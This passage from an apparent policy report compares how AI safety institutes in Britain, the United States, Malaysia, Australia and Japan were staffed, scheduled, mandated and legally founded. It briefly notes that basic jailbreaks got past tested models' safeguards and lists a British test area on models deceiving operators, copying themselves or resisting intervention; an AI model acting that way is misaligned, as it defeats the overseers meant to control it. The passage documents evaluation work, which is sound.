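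The winter figures show how the measure could make a growing team seem to stagnate. Total experience rose only 12%, from 150 to 168 years, but the number of researchers may have grown much faster. A written answer republished by Parallel Parliament put the taskforce's researchers at 14. The answer is undated, but the taskforce used that name only from September until the beginning of November 2023. If the answer dates from late October, the team grew by almost two-thirds by February, while its members' average experience fell from nearly 11 years to just over seven. Hiring less experienced people would be sensible for a young organisation, since senior researchers need people to write code and run tests, but Hogarth's indicator would have barely reflected it. If the answer dates from September, the growth came partly before the summit and the comparison doesn't hold.

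Above all, the figure doesn't measure output. The team could have reached 168 years without testing a single model. For about four months the figure was useful evidence that serious researchers would join a government, but it became less useful once that was clear.

### Whether the institute met its staffing target

The February target of 50 to 60 people by the end of 2024 is the clearest promise in the four reports, but the public record does not show whether the institute met it. Hogarth most likely meant technical researchers, because he wrote of growing "to a team of 50-60" straight after giving their number. In May he reported more than 30. Ilott and Leung gave no staff figure in November, six weeks before the deadline, although their review covered almost everything else the institute had done.

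Up to May, the institute grew a little too slowly to reach the bottom of the range. It went from 23 people to just over 30 in three and a half months. That is about two more a month, when it needed nearly three, and at that rate it would have ended the year with around 45. Faster growth was possible, particularly with a new office in San Francisco to recruit from, but nobody has published the year-end figure that would confirm it.

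The institute eventually passed the target. Its staff page now gives more than 100 technical staff, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast from March 2026, put the number at roughly 100. The institute therefore met its target either on time or within the following 14 months. The difference matters mainly to anyone using the British record as a benchmark, because "50 to 60 technical staff within 18 months" was an announced plan that possibly no one has achieved.

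Technical staff were a minority of the people involved. In February 2024 the institute and the department's AI policy directorate together had roughly 200 officials, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A government that copied only the team of 23 researchers would reproduce a small part of the British effort.

### May and November 2024: from staff to output

Hogarth organised the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) around a shift from building capacity to releasing products. He listed the "state capacity" the institute had built under one heading, and three products under the next, "…and now we ship". The report was published the day before the Seoul summit, 11 months after he arrived.

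The first product was a set of results from tests the institute had run in April on publicly available models. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards. The testers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on these models. The findings in the February paper had come mainly from the summit demonstrations, while the May results came from an exercise the institute had designed to measure models.

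The second product was Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations. The third was the interim version of Bengio's scientific report.

Inspect may be the best evidence of progress in the series, because outsiders can download it and judge it themselves. By November, Ilott and Leung reported that other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using it, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described it as popular with businesses and governments. The institute didn't need anyone's permission to build it, so a similar tool is a realistic early goal for a new institute that has engineers but no access agreements.

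The November review's main figure, 16 models evaluated, was finally a measure of output, though a rough one. Ilott and Leung described three types of test: automated sets of hundreds of questions, which give a quick reading; in-depth sessions in which specialists probe a model; and controlled studies, similar to medical trials, of whether a model helps ordinary users complete harmful tasks. The review does not break down the 16 by type of test or by whether the model was already public.

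Outsiders could check very few of the results. In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it had reported results for four models, but MPs had counted five in the May publication, so the number is slightly uncertain. Ilott and Leung explained that the institute could not release everything because the findings often included sensitive material. That is a fair reason to withhold details of a biological weapons test, but a weaker reason to withhold the models' names.

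### Outside scrutiny of the testing claims

The progress reports are least precise about pre-deployment testing, the institute's central purpose. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute had started such testing on "models from leading AI companies". In May he mentioned tests on "a frontier model" before its deployment and "real engagement" from the companies. A reader of the February report would have expected more than one completed case by May, though the two statements could both be true if most of the work announced in February was still under way or had not yet reached unreleased models.

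The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had questioned Mian, looked into this in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published eight days after the fourth progress report. The MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing team". They also cited an April report by Politico that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, had declined to confirm in the House of Commons which models the institute would test. The committee did not establish that Politico was right, but said such a lack of access would undermine the institute's mission.

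The MPs asked for more useful progress reports than the ones the institute was writing. They wanted the government to name the models tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made changes as a result or had refused to. They also wanted it to name any company that had denied access. The November review includes none of this, though it does name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that had worked with the institute on testing.

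In January 2025, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public launch. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test told him that it had found no significant new risks. On this evidence, at least three of the 16 evaluations were the kind the government had founded the institute to do, and access had widened since the spring.

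Perrigo considered the institute the most advanced government programme of its kind and reported that it had won the industry's respect. But he wrote that it had not yet proved that its testing made AI systems safer, because it often did not publish its results or how the companies responded to them.

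## Schedules set in advance in the United States, Malaysia and Australia

The British institute chose its measures of progress during its work, and Hogarth left the main one out of his fourth report. A schedule set in advance is a better test because outsiders can compare it with what happened. Three governments have produced such schedules. President Biden gave NIST a list of dated tasks, the Malaysian government gave its National AI Office a list for its first year, and Australian officials wrote a plan that their department later released under freedom of information law.

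Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) included a task that was due before the guidelines it depended on. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Commerce Department had only 90 days to start collecting developers' test results, and those tests were supposed to follow NIST's guidelines, which might not exist for another six months. The order therefore listed what companies should report in the meantime.

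### The United States: 270 days

Most of NIST's tasks under Biden's executive order were due by 26 July 2024, 270 days after he issued it. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists nine tasks, and founding an institute is not among them. Harris announced the institute two days after the order, and the Commerce Department described it as support for the work Biden had assigned. The institute therefore began with deadlines it had not set, and 100 of the 270 days had passed by the time Kelly became director. She said in the NIST announcement that the tasks in the order would come first.

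The table compares seven of the nine tasks with what NIST did.

| Task | Due | What NIST did | Deadline met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 27 April 2024 | Agreement with a non-profit research consortium, 16 February 2024 | Yes |
| Report to White House officials on labelling and detecting AI-generated content | 26 June 2024 | Public draft, 29 April 2024; final version, 20 November 2024 | Unclear |
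| Write a guide to the risks of generative AI | 26 July 2024 | Final version, 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| Write a guide to developing AI software securely | 26 July 2024 | Final version, 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| Start an initiative on evaluating harmful capabilities | 26 July 2024 | Evaluation programme for generative AI, 29 April 2024 | In part |
| Set guidelines for red-teaming and for managing the risks of powerful models | 26 July 2024 | Draft guidance on preventing misuse, 26 July 2024 | In part |
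| Help make testing environments available | 26 July 2024 | Free testing software, 26 July 2024 | Probably |

The other two tasks were to write guidelines on a privacy technique, which NIST had drafted by 11 December 2023, and a plan for working with other countries on AI standards, which it finished on 26 July 2024.

NIST did best where it could extend its existing work. The two guides add generative AI to its frameworks for risk management and secure software. NIST released drafts in April, took comments, and published the final versions on the last permitted day, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The drafts came out on 29 April, just after the 180-day mark, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. None of them was due then; NIST's 180-day task was the one on synthetic DNA, which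 it had started ten weeks early.

The evaluation programme only partly matches what Biden asked for. He wanted a focus on capabilities that could cause harm, such as hacking and biological weapons, but the programme's first challenge was about telling AI-generated content from human work.

Biden required NIST's parent department to submit the report on AI-generated content to two officials but did not require it to publish the report. The department may have submitted it on time in June, five months before the final version came out. Guidance on the same subject was due 180 days after the submission, so an outsider who does not know when the officials received the report cannot work out the deadline.

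Only one of the products released on 26 July, the draft guidance on misuse, came from the institute itself. It recommends seven approaches for developers, and NIST took comments on it until 9 September. Biden had told NIST to "establish" guidelines, and a draft still open for comment falls short of that.

Late hiring probably explains why the institute's document was a first draft when the others were final. The institute had a director and a chief technology officer in February, but it did not have the rest of its leadership until 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The five newcomers included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. According to the fuller release from the U.S. Department of Commerce, he would be in charge of designing and running tests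 of frontier models and would also contribute to guidance. He had 101 days until the deadline, whereas the staff who wrote the April drafts had been at work since at least December, when NIST asked the public for information.

NIST assembled its consortium of outside organisations sooner. It invited applications on 2 November 2023, three days after the order, and Raimondo announced more than 200 members on 8 February 2024, the day after she named Kelly. The members came from companies, universities, advocacy groups and the public sector, and most had to sign a research agreement with NIST. The law firm Husch Blackwell lists five working groups, on generative AI risk, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The first four match tasks in the order. How much the members helped NIST meet the deadlines is unclear, because it released its first drafts less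 than 12 weeks after the members were announced.

An official claim to have met a deadline is weaker evidence than a published document. In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all the 180-day requirements, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order until June 2024, applied a stricter standard and looked for public proof. The White House had declared on 29 January that the 90-day rule on collecting developers' test results was in force, but Stanford HAI marked it as still in progress, partly because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to report.

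The American schedule succeeded on its own terms, but it suited an agency that writes guidance. NIST could release a document on the 270th day even if it was unfinished, and none of its nine tasks required it to test a model. Biden's deadlines encouraged the American team to produce documents rather than the striking demonstrations that the Bletchley summit had encouraged from the British team.

### Malaysia: seven deliverables in twelve months

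Malaysia's schedule was for setting up a national AI office and did not include model testing. The Cabinet approved the office on 28 August 2024 and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim opened it on 12 December, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024). Its budget was 10 million ringgit, and its head, Sam Majid, came from the communications regulator. For its first 12 months, the office was to operate inside MyDIGITAL, an existing government corporation, while officials decided on its permanent form.

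Chapree (2024), in *National AI Office officially opens its doors*, listed seven deliverables for the same 12 months:

- an action plan for 2026 to 2030
- a regulatory framework for AI adoption
- faster adoption of AI
- a code of ethics
- a study of AI's impact for the government
- a national report on AI trends
- datasets related to AI

Of the seven items, a trend report is easy to check because it either exists or doesn't, but "faster adoption" has no end point, and almost any activity would count towards it. After 100 days the ministry reported that more than 400,000 civil servants had access to AI through a Google platform. It described the seven items as "core pillars" on which the office was making significant progress, according to The Star's *NAIO marks first 100 days in driving Malaysia's AI transformation* (2025). The word "pillars" doesn't imply a deadline, so it made the list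 sound less like a set of promises.

Of the seven deliverables, only the action plan has a clear publication date, 28 July 2026, about seven and a half months late. The government's own list of milestones, in AI Malaysia's *About NAIO*, has no entries between the office's opening and that day, and gives no date for the other six deliverables. They may still have been published, since officials might leave a trend report or a dataset off a list of national milestones. The office also did work beyond the seven deliverables. In March 2026, for example, it supported the launch of a national platform for AI standards, which KPMG (2026) described as a sign that the government was moving faster than many companies expected.

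The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave a series of dates for the action plan and for a separate AI governance bill.

| When | Action plan | Governance bill |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Due within 12 months | |
| October 2025 | To be tabled in December 2025 | |
| February 2026 | | In Parliament during 2026 |
| March 2026 | | With the Cabinet by mid-2026 |
| May 2026 | Launch in the third quarter | |
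| July 2026 | Launched | Complete by the end of 2026 |
| September 2026 | | In Parliament by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest |
| October 2026 | | In Parliament early in 2027 |

Drafting seems to have caused most of the plan's delay. The office was still writing the plan in October 2025, when Gobind promised it for December, according to The Star's *National AI Action Plan 2026-2030 to be tabled in December* (2025). In May 2026, when the plan was almost five months late, he said that officials had put together a final version after several drafts and would take it to the Cabinet, as The Star's *AI action plan poised for 3Q launch* (2026) reported. The Cabinet stage and launch preparations took less than three months more, and the plan came out after more than half of its first year had passed. Gobind did not explain why the drafting took so long. It could have been a shortage of staff,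 disagreement between ministries or a change in the plan's scope.

The final version has 28 initiatives. Fourteen are for particular sectors, such as health care, cities and public services, according to AI Malaysia's fact sheet. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* groups the plan's aims under talent, policy, infrastructure, digital trust and investment.

On the day of the launch, Anwar also replaced the office with AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent government-owned company with a wider mandate. The office had been due to spend 12 months inside MyDIGITAL but stayed for more than 19. The government may have held back the plan until the company was ready to carry it out, or held back the company until the plan was ready, but no official has confirmed either explanation.

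The third announcement that day was the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe). The seven deliverables of 2024 did not include an institute, so it cannot be called early or late. AI Malaysia lists it as one of the company's six functions, alongside strategy, coordination, governance, international partnerships and capability development. GovInsider reported that it would give regulators and other organisations technical help in assessing and reducing AI risks. 28 July 2026 is therefore a better founding date for Malaysia than December 2024, if the founding is dated by its announcement.

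It is unclear whether Malaysia's institute has started work. In October, Gobind mentioned an initiative called AI Safe, presumably the same body, which assesses security risks and develops safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *MIMOS expands digital trust and AI security efforts*. But on 24 November he told Parliament that the government was still developing the institute, as Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reported. He said its purpose was to research, test and assess AI safety risks and to develop evaluation methods and standards. Four months of preparation is not unusual, given that Australia took longer to find a head. Unlike Australia, however, Malaysia has not set dates for the institute's first tests or publications, so it will be harder to say later whether they were on time.

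The governance bill has fallen further behind schedule than the plan. In February 2026 Gobind expected to put it before Parliament that year (Malay Mail, *Digital minister confirms AI governance bill to combat deepfakes*, 2026). In September he still thought this possible but gave the first quarter of 2027 as the latest date (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026). By October he expected to do so early in 2027 (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). Even under the July target, the government could complete a draft by the end of 2026 and not put it before Parliament until the following year.

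The bill is meant to require safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, and to set up incident reporting. Such a law would give the institute's findings more practical effect, since regulators could use them to enforce its rules. The bill does not seem to have delayed the institute, which the government announced during consultation on the bill.

### Australia: "early in 2026"

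Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, announced the institute on 25 November 2025 and said he expected it to be "up and running early in 2026" (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Australia's most precise schedule was in a plan his department had finished the day before, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The plan sets out what officials expected to do, starting with the week of the announcement, and became public only when someone requested it.

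| Step | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 25 November 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Funding | Mid-year budget statement | December 2025 |
| First staff join | From December 2025 | Not public |
| Institute operating | "Early in 2026" (minister); from April 2026 (officials) | No clear date |
| In-house testing of frontier models | By 30 April 2026 | Not public |
| Head in post | No date released | May 2026 |
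| First projects described in public | No date released | July 2026 |

The papers suggest that the Australian government timed the announcement of its institute to fit the political calendar. It fell during National AI Week, on the day of an industry event at the National Press Club and a week before the planned release of the government's National AI Plan. The department supplied a draft press release and talking points at the minister's request on 20 and 21 November. In the week of the announcement, officials still had to create a project board, form a project team and write the full establishment plan. They were to define the institute's scope, objectives and performance indicators later.

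Ayres mentioned preparatory work over the previous few months, and his department already had people following AI risks and dealing with foreign institutes. But this preparation covers only part of the 18 months since the Seoul summit. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said at the same press conference that Australia had committed in Seoul to founding an institute, which is a stronger promise than the declaration's text contains.

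#### Money and staff

Lack of money can't explain much of the delay after the announcement. Ayres refused to give a figure in November because the treasurer and finance minister would announce it. The budget statement followed within weeks and included A$29.8 million over four years. The department could plan before it received the new money, though it presumably could not commit any of it.

Hiring and buying equipment are more likely causes. The department warned ministers that recruiting staff and buying computer systems would take several months and slow down over the December and January holidays. It followed the ordinary rules for both, including the civil service's normal hiring procedure. It told ministers that its planning for both was well advanced. However, recruitment planning was still on its task list for the week of the announcement, so it had probably not advertised the jobs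 by then.

Officials set an ambitious timetable for December, when they meant to start bringing in technical staff, set up the computer systems and establish a testing capability. They listed recruitment interest, technical onboarding and IT procurement among the dependencies and risks. Slow hiring delays the other steps, because an institute needs people who understand the tests to choose the computers, and it needs the computers to run the tests. Most people who started in December would have had to come from the department or another part of government, because few outsiders could apply, pass security checks and start so quickly.

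By February 2026, officials expected the institute to be operational from April. They now planned it as a branch of the department with four teams. One team would evaluate models, and the other three would watch for emerging risks, advise agencies and regulators, and track what those regulators did. Those three could begin useful work without a testing laboratory, so the minister's promise that the institute would be "up and running" was easier to keep than it sounded, as long as it did not require the institute to be testing models.

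The institute's role had also become narrower, or at least clearer. In November the Australian government had promised that the institute would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. According to the February paper to ministers, it would not be a compliance or enforcement body and would have no statutory powers. One practical advantage of the change was that an institute without new powers did not have to wait for Parliament to pass a law.

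#### A head and the first projects

Kate Conroy, a philosopher and Royal Australian Air Force reservist, started as head of the institute in May 2026. May would not normally count as "early in 2026". It was also after the officials' 30 April target for in-house testing, so if they met that target, they did so before she started. Hiring a senior executive was among the first tasks on their November list, which suggests that they wanted someone in the post sooner.

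In July, Charlton gave the most detailed public account of the institute's work up to that point, according to *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). He called the institute a national testing capability. Its first projects were a study of the risks that arise when AI agents interact, with the Gradient Institute, and work on alignment (getting AI systems to act according to their users' values and goals), with the national science agency, CSIRO. Conroy said she planned to address both harms already affecting Australians and risks from frontier models.

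The British taskforce also relied on partners' skills in its first months, so the joint projects are a sensible way to start. But they do not show whether the institute could test a frontier model on its own by July. Weatherall mentions no completed test, and she questions whether the institute's budget is large enough for its work.

The competing announcement of the National AI Plan might also have slowed the work. The departmental division building the institute also handled wider AI policy, and it had to coordinate the institute's publicity with the plan. Its list for the first week included deciding how to balance the new work against its usual business. Officials therefore expected some strain on their time, but the list doesn't show how many weeks, if any, they lost.

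The department blacked out almost all of the February update's section on progress towards opening the institute before releasing the document, along with many of the entries on dependencies and risks in the November plan. Outsiders can see the date by which officials meant to start testing frontier models, but not whether officials still expected to meet it two months beforehand. The redacted passages might have shown this.

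## What the first strategy papers commit an institute to

Outsiders usually learn what a new institute is for from its founding paper, the first official document that states its mission, scope and functions, but Australian officials wrote their establishment plan for ministers, not for the public. A useful founding paper has four parts. The mission gives the institute's purpose in a sentence or two. The scope covers the AI systems and harms it will study. The functions are the kinds of work it will do, such as testing models or writing guidance, and the exclusions are the things it will not do, such as regulating companies.

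A national AI strategy covers many more topics than a founding paper. Australia's National AI Plan discusses the institute in its safety section, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, which also covers consumer law, copyright, medical devices and privacy. A research agenda is more technical than a founding paper and lists the problems an institute's scientists intend to work on. Britain published its founding paper in November 2023 and its first research agenda in May 2025, according to Charlton's July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*.

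### Britain: "minimise surprise"

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave its institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, explained the wording in her foreword by comparing the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that surprised Western governments in 1957.

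The institute's mission is to keep the government informed about AI risks rather than to make AI safe. Even if AI became more dangerous, the institute would have done its job if it had warned ministers in time. This aim is realistic for a body that cannot give companies orders, but success is hard to measure because nobody can count the surprises an institute prevented.

The institute was to concentrate on the most advanced AI, including open-source models, but the government defined AI safety broadly, to include deliberate and accidental harms at every scale from one person to the whole world. The institute's scope included security from the start, more than a year before the word was added to its name.

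The government gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing foundational research and exchanging information. Early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** how much a model could help someone with hacking, chemical or biological weapons, or disinformation
- **Societal impacts:** biased outputs, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions, which testers would study partly after release
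- **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to their attempts to intervene

The other two functions are research and information sharing. The government thought evaluations might never be able to assess some risks, so it wanted the institute to research better tests and safer systems, particularly where companies and universities were doing little. It also thought that competition law and trade secrets kept developers from sharing what they knew with one another, and that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary.

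The institute is not a regulator and does not determine regulation, certify models or decide on releases. Refusing to certify models stops companies from using a test as a seal of approval, but it also means that a finding of serious danger obliges nobody to act. The government wrote that it was developing processes for companies to respond to such findings, but did not describe them.

### The United States: safety as a science

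The US institute published *Vision, Mission, and Strategic Goals* on 21 May 2024, as the Seoul summit began. Its vision of safe and responsible AI innovation rests on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. In a July interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the director, Elizabeth Kelly, described the mission as advancing the science of AI safety, which to her meant both assessing and reducing risks.

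The paper has three strategic goals, and the work that the department announced fits under them fairly naturally:

- **Advance the science of AI safety:** technical research and tests of advanced models
- **Articulate, demonstrate and disseminate safety practices:** guidelines on evaluations and on ways to reduce risk
- **Support institutions, communities and coordination:** work with industry and civil society, and a global network of institutes

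The American mission requires more of an institute than the British one. An institute that only has to prevent surprise can stop once it has reported what a model can do, but Kelly also wanted hers to find out which safeguards work and tell developers. She argued that this guidance was necessary because laboratories, research groups and non-profits were all producing different best practices.

Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, who interviewed Kelly, asked why government staff should do fundamental research, since other agencies usually fund or perform it. Kelly replied that too many basic questions were still open, including why models produce some of their outputs. She said research would improve the tests and the guidance, and testing would show researchers what to study next. She also pointed to NIST's long scientific record.

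Kelly limited the institute's scope to frontier models. She said existing regulators could deal with AI in decisions about loans or jobs while her institute studied the underlying models. She also told CSIS that the institute was not a regulatory organisation, and companies were free to ignore its guidance.

### Present harms and frontier risks

The Japanese and Australian institutes have broader founding statements. Japan's Cabinet Office set out the government's plans in a six-slide paper, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* ("On the future activities of the AI Safety Institute", 2024). Two of the slides describe the British institute and the American institute's consortium. Australia issued its founding statements in stages, beginning with the press release of November 2025.

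| Institute | Purpose | Present harms or frontier risks | Checking companies' compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Frontier risks lead; societal harms are one of four test areas | No |
| US | Advance the science of AI safety | Frontier models, including their use to make fake content | No |
| Japan | Examine methods and standards for evaluating safety | No order of priority | Not among its first duties |
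| Australia | Evaluate AI capabilities, share information and support action on risks | Both | Promised at first, then changed to support for regulators |

Japan's institute deliberately left its priorities open. The Japan AI Safety Institute's June presentation, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), gives it a flexible scope covering social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) includes fairness, privacy and transparency in its definition of AI safety. A shop's chatbot that leaks customers' details is therefore as much its concern as a frontier model that can help with a cyber-attack. This broad scope suits the institute because its first job was to write guides for ordinary businesses.

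The Australian government distinguished "upstream risks", which come from a model's capabilities and training, from "downstream harms", which people experience when someone uses the system. In July 2026 Charlton called them two "horizons", a near one that included unsafe chatbots for children and automated decisions that nobody can explain, and a far one that included biological weapons and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He argued that focusing on one should not mean neglecting the other.

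Testing frontier models and dealing with present harms require different work. Testing a frontier model takes specialists and computing power, and the point is to act before the evidence is complete. Finding out whether automated decisions are unfair to welfare claimants takes complaints, records and knowledge of the law, which regulators already have. Under the Australian plan, regulators stay responsible for harms in their own fields and report gaps in the law to the institute, so the institute's work on present harms is mostly coordination.

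An institute might put frontier risks first because few other public bodies can assess them, while many already deal with consumer protection or discrimination. The argument for starting with present harms is that they are certain and voters can see them. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton cited a survey in which only 30% of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share among 47 countries. An institute that ignored the harms people had already experienced might struggle to keep public support.

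Frontier risks seem the better priority for a small institute in a country with capable regulators. Only one of the Australian institute's four planned teams was to test models, and requests from agencies could easily take up the others' time. Britain found a reasonable compromise by including societal harms among its test areas but leaving individual cases to other bodies.

### Whether an institute checks compliance

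The Australian government originally promised its institute a compliance role, but dropped it within weeks. Based on that promise, Information Age reported that the institute would ensure that AI companies complied with the law. The National AI Plan, due a week after that report, instead had the institute support existing regulators in ensuring compliance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' advertisement for the institute's head described the institute as neither a regulator nor a statutory body.

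When Prime Minister Kishida announced Japan's institute in December 2023, its possible functions included accrediting AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. The provisional duties set out two months later did not include accreditation, and by June 2024 the institute planned only to help others consider how certification might work.

The British government suggested that its institute might develop methods for verifying compliance with British or foreign AI rules, but left the checking to others. This is a neater approach, because a regulator can use such a method without the institute passing on anything a developer told it in confidence.

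Australia's supporting role is harder to keep separate from enforcement. Suppose a developer voluntarily provides a model, and a test suggests that the product breaks consumer law. Other developers may stop cooperating if the institute tells the regulator, but keeping quiet would fail the agency it is supposed to support. A government that wants an institute both to test voluntarily provided models and to support regulators should decide before the first test whether the institute will report such findings.

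### Could an outsider tell whether they kept their promises?

The table takes three commitments from each government's founding statements. The American meeting comes from the announcement that accompanied the strategy.

| Commitment | Can an outsider check? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **UK:** house the secretariat for Bengio's scientific report | Yes | Kept; interim report published in May 2024 |
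| **UK:** start a process "shortly" to appoint a chief executive | Hardly | Unclear; the institute had a director by November 2024 |
| **UK:** seek partners' views on the first research agenda | Only the agenda itself | Agenda published in May 2025; consultation unclear |
| **US:** test advanced models | Only if it publishes results | Joint test with Britain and Singapore by November 2024 |
| **US:** develop guidelines on evaluations and reducing risk | Yes, but without a deadline | Begun; draft on misuse published in July 2024 |
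| **US:** bring institutes together near San Francisco in 2024 | Yes | Kept, in November 2024 |
| **Japan:** publish a translation of NIST's risk framework by the end of March 2024 | Yes | Late; published in July |
| **Japan:** publish a comparison of that framework with Japanese guidelines by the end of May | Yes | First part in April, second in September |
| **Japan:** draft a red-teaming procedure by about August | Only once it is public | Guide published in September |
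| **Australia:** be able to ensure that companies obey the law | Yes | Dropped |
| **Australia:** carry out technical assessments | Only if it publishes results | Testing under way by July 2026, according to the minister |
| **Australia:** publish research | Yes, but without a deadline | Contributions to joint reports |

Japan's government set the most deadlines, so its record looks the worst at first glance. The translation was more than three months late. At least some of that delay was reasonable, because the institute checked its wording with the American government so that both countries would interpret the terms the same way. The comparison of guidelines was an easier promise to keep, because Japanese officials had started on it in January 2024, before the institute opened.

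The British paper has more detail but weaker commitments. The government wrote that the institute "will" run evaluations and "expects to" consult on research, and that its work on information exchange "could" include helping to set up a way for the public to report harms from AI. Leaving out that last item would not break a promise. Even on the chief executive, the government promised only to start a process, so it could have kept its promise without appointing anyone.

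Testing is the central function of both the British and American institutes, and it is among the hardest to check. The British government promised to share results "as appropriate", which allows the institute to publish almost everything or almost nothing. The government could have made a firmer commitment by promising to publish, each year, the number of unreleased models tested and the number of refusals by developers. These figures would have been less sensitive than the names that MPs later asked for.

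Australia has the same problem. Charlton declared the institute operational at a summit in Canberra. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* gives the date as 2 June 2026, which is about two months after the April start that officials had expected. In July he said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. His statement is better evidence of activity than a plan, but he named no model and gave no results. It also leaves open whether the institute met the officials' April target for in-house testing.

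### Hiring first or writing first

The British government hired researchers before it wrote the paper. Three of the paper's four evaluation priorities (misuse, harm to society and loss of control) match subjects the taskforce had just demonstrated at Bletchley or was about to test. Ministers could therefore promise work that their researchers had already tried, if only in rough form. The researchers' experience may also explain why the government was so frank about what evaluations could miss.

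A drawback of hiring first is that people join before anyone has settled what they will do, which may help explain the early changes among the taskforce's senior recruits.

The Americans appointed leaders, then wrote the paper, then did much of their hiring. A published strategy lets candidates judge the job before they apply, and the Commerce Department announced with it that the institute would use a new base in the San Francisco Bay Area to recruit. Writing the paper after the first appointments also gave Kelly time to change her mind. In March 2024, according to Nextgov's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach*, she described three pillars: testing, safety and security protocols, and guidance on AI-generated content. By May the science of AI safety had become the first goal, and AI-generated content no longer had its own heading. Paul Christiano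 and four other senior colleagues had joined in between and may have prompted the change, though the timing alone does not prove it.

Leaders without a testing team can set goals more easily than they can specify tests. What each institute published after its strategy paper is consistent with this. The British institute published findings from model tests three months after its paper, and the American institute published draft guidance two months after its own. The comparison is imperfect, though, because President Biden had already given NIST a deadline for guidance. Both governments also timed their papers for a summit rather than waiting until their staff thought the papers were ready.

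A new institute should settle its mission and exclusions before recruiting, but it can leave the detailed list of evaluations until its first few researchers have tried some. Researchers need to know whether they are joining a laboratory or a regulator, and developers need to know who will see their models. The Australian government announced a compliance role before officials had defined the institute's scope, and had to withdraw it while setting the institute up.

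## The legal act that creates an institute and the body that hosts it

A government founding an institute chooses a legal act to create it and an organisation to host it, though people often treat these as one choice. The act largely determines who can later redirect or close the institute. The host determines most of the everyday rules, such as how the institute hires and buys computers, who approves its spending and who can demand to see its papers.

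A government can choose an institute's legal basis and its host body independently. South Korea's institute appears in an act of parliament and sits inside a government-funded laboratory. No act mentions the British institute, and the prime minister has already moved it between departments.

| Legal act | Case | Host | Time taken | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's decision | UK | Science department, now the Cabinet Office | 7 days from announcement to launch | The prime minister |
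| Minister's decision | Australia | Industry department | About 6 months from announcement to opening | Ministers |
| Presidential direction | US | NIST | 2 days from order to announcement, 14 more weeks to a director | The president or commerce secretary |
| Designation | Singapore | A university centre, with IMDA | 1 day after the Seoul declaration | Probably IMDA |
| Company | Malaysia | AI Malaysia Berhad | 23 months from Cabinet approval of the original office | The company's owner |
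| Legislation | South Korea | A government-funded laboratory | Over 4 years from first bill to passage | The legislature, and in practice the minister |
| Legislation and decree | Spain | A separate agency attached to a ministry | 20 months from first law to decree | The cabinet or the legislature |

The times run between different steps, so they give only a rough idea of how the forms compare.

### A minister's decision

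Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the British institute by announcing it on 26 October 2023. A week later, Donelan told a House of Lords committee that the government would publish the institute's functions and scope that day (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The founding paper was a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament without asking for a vote. The taskforce was already part of the science department, so the government did not have to set up a new legal body.

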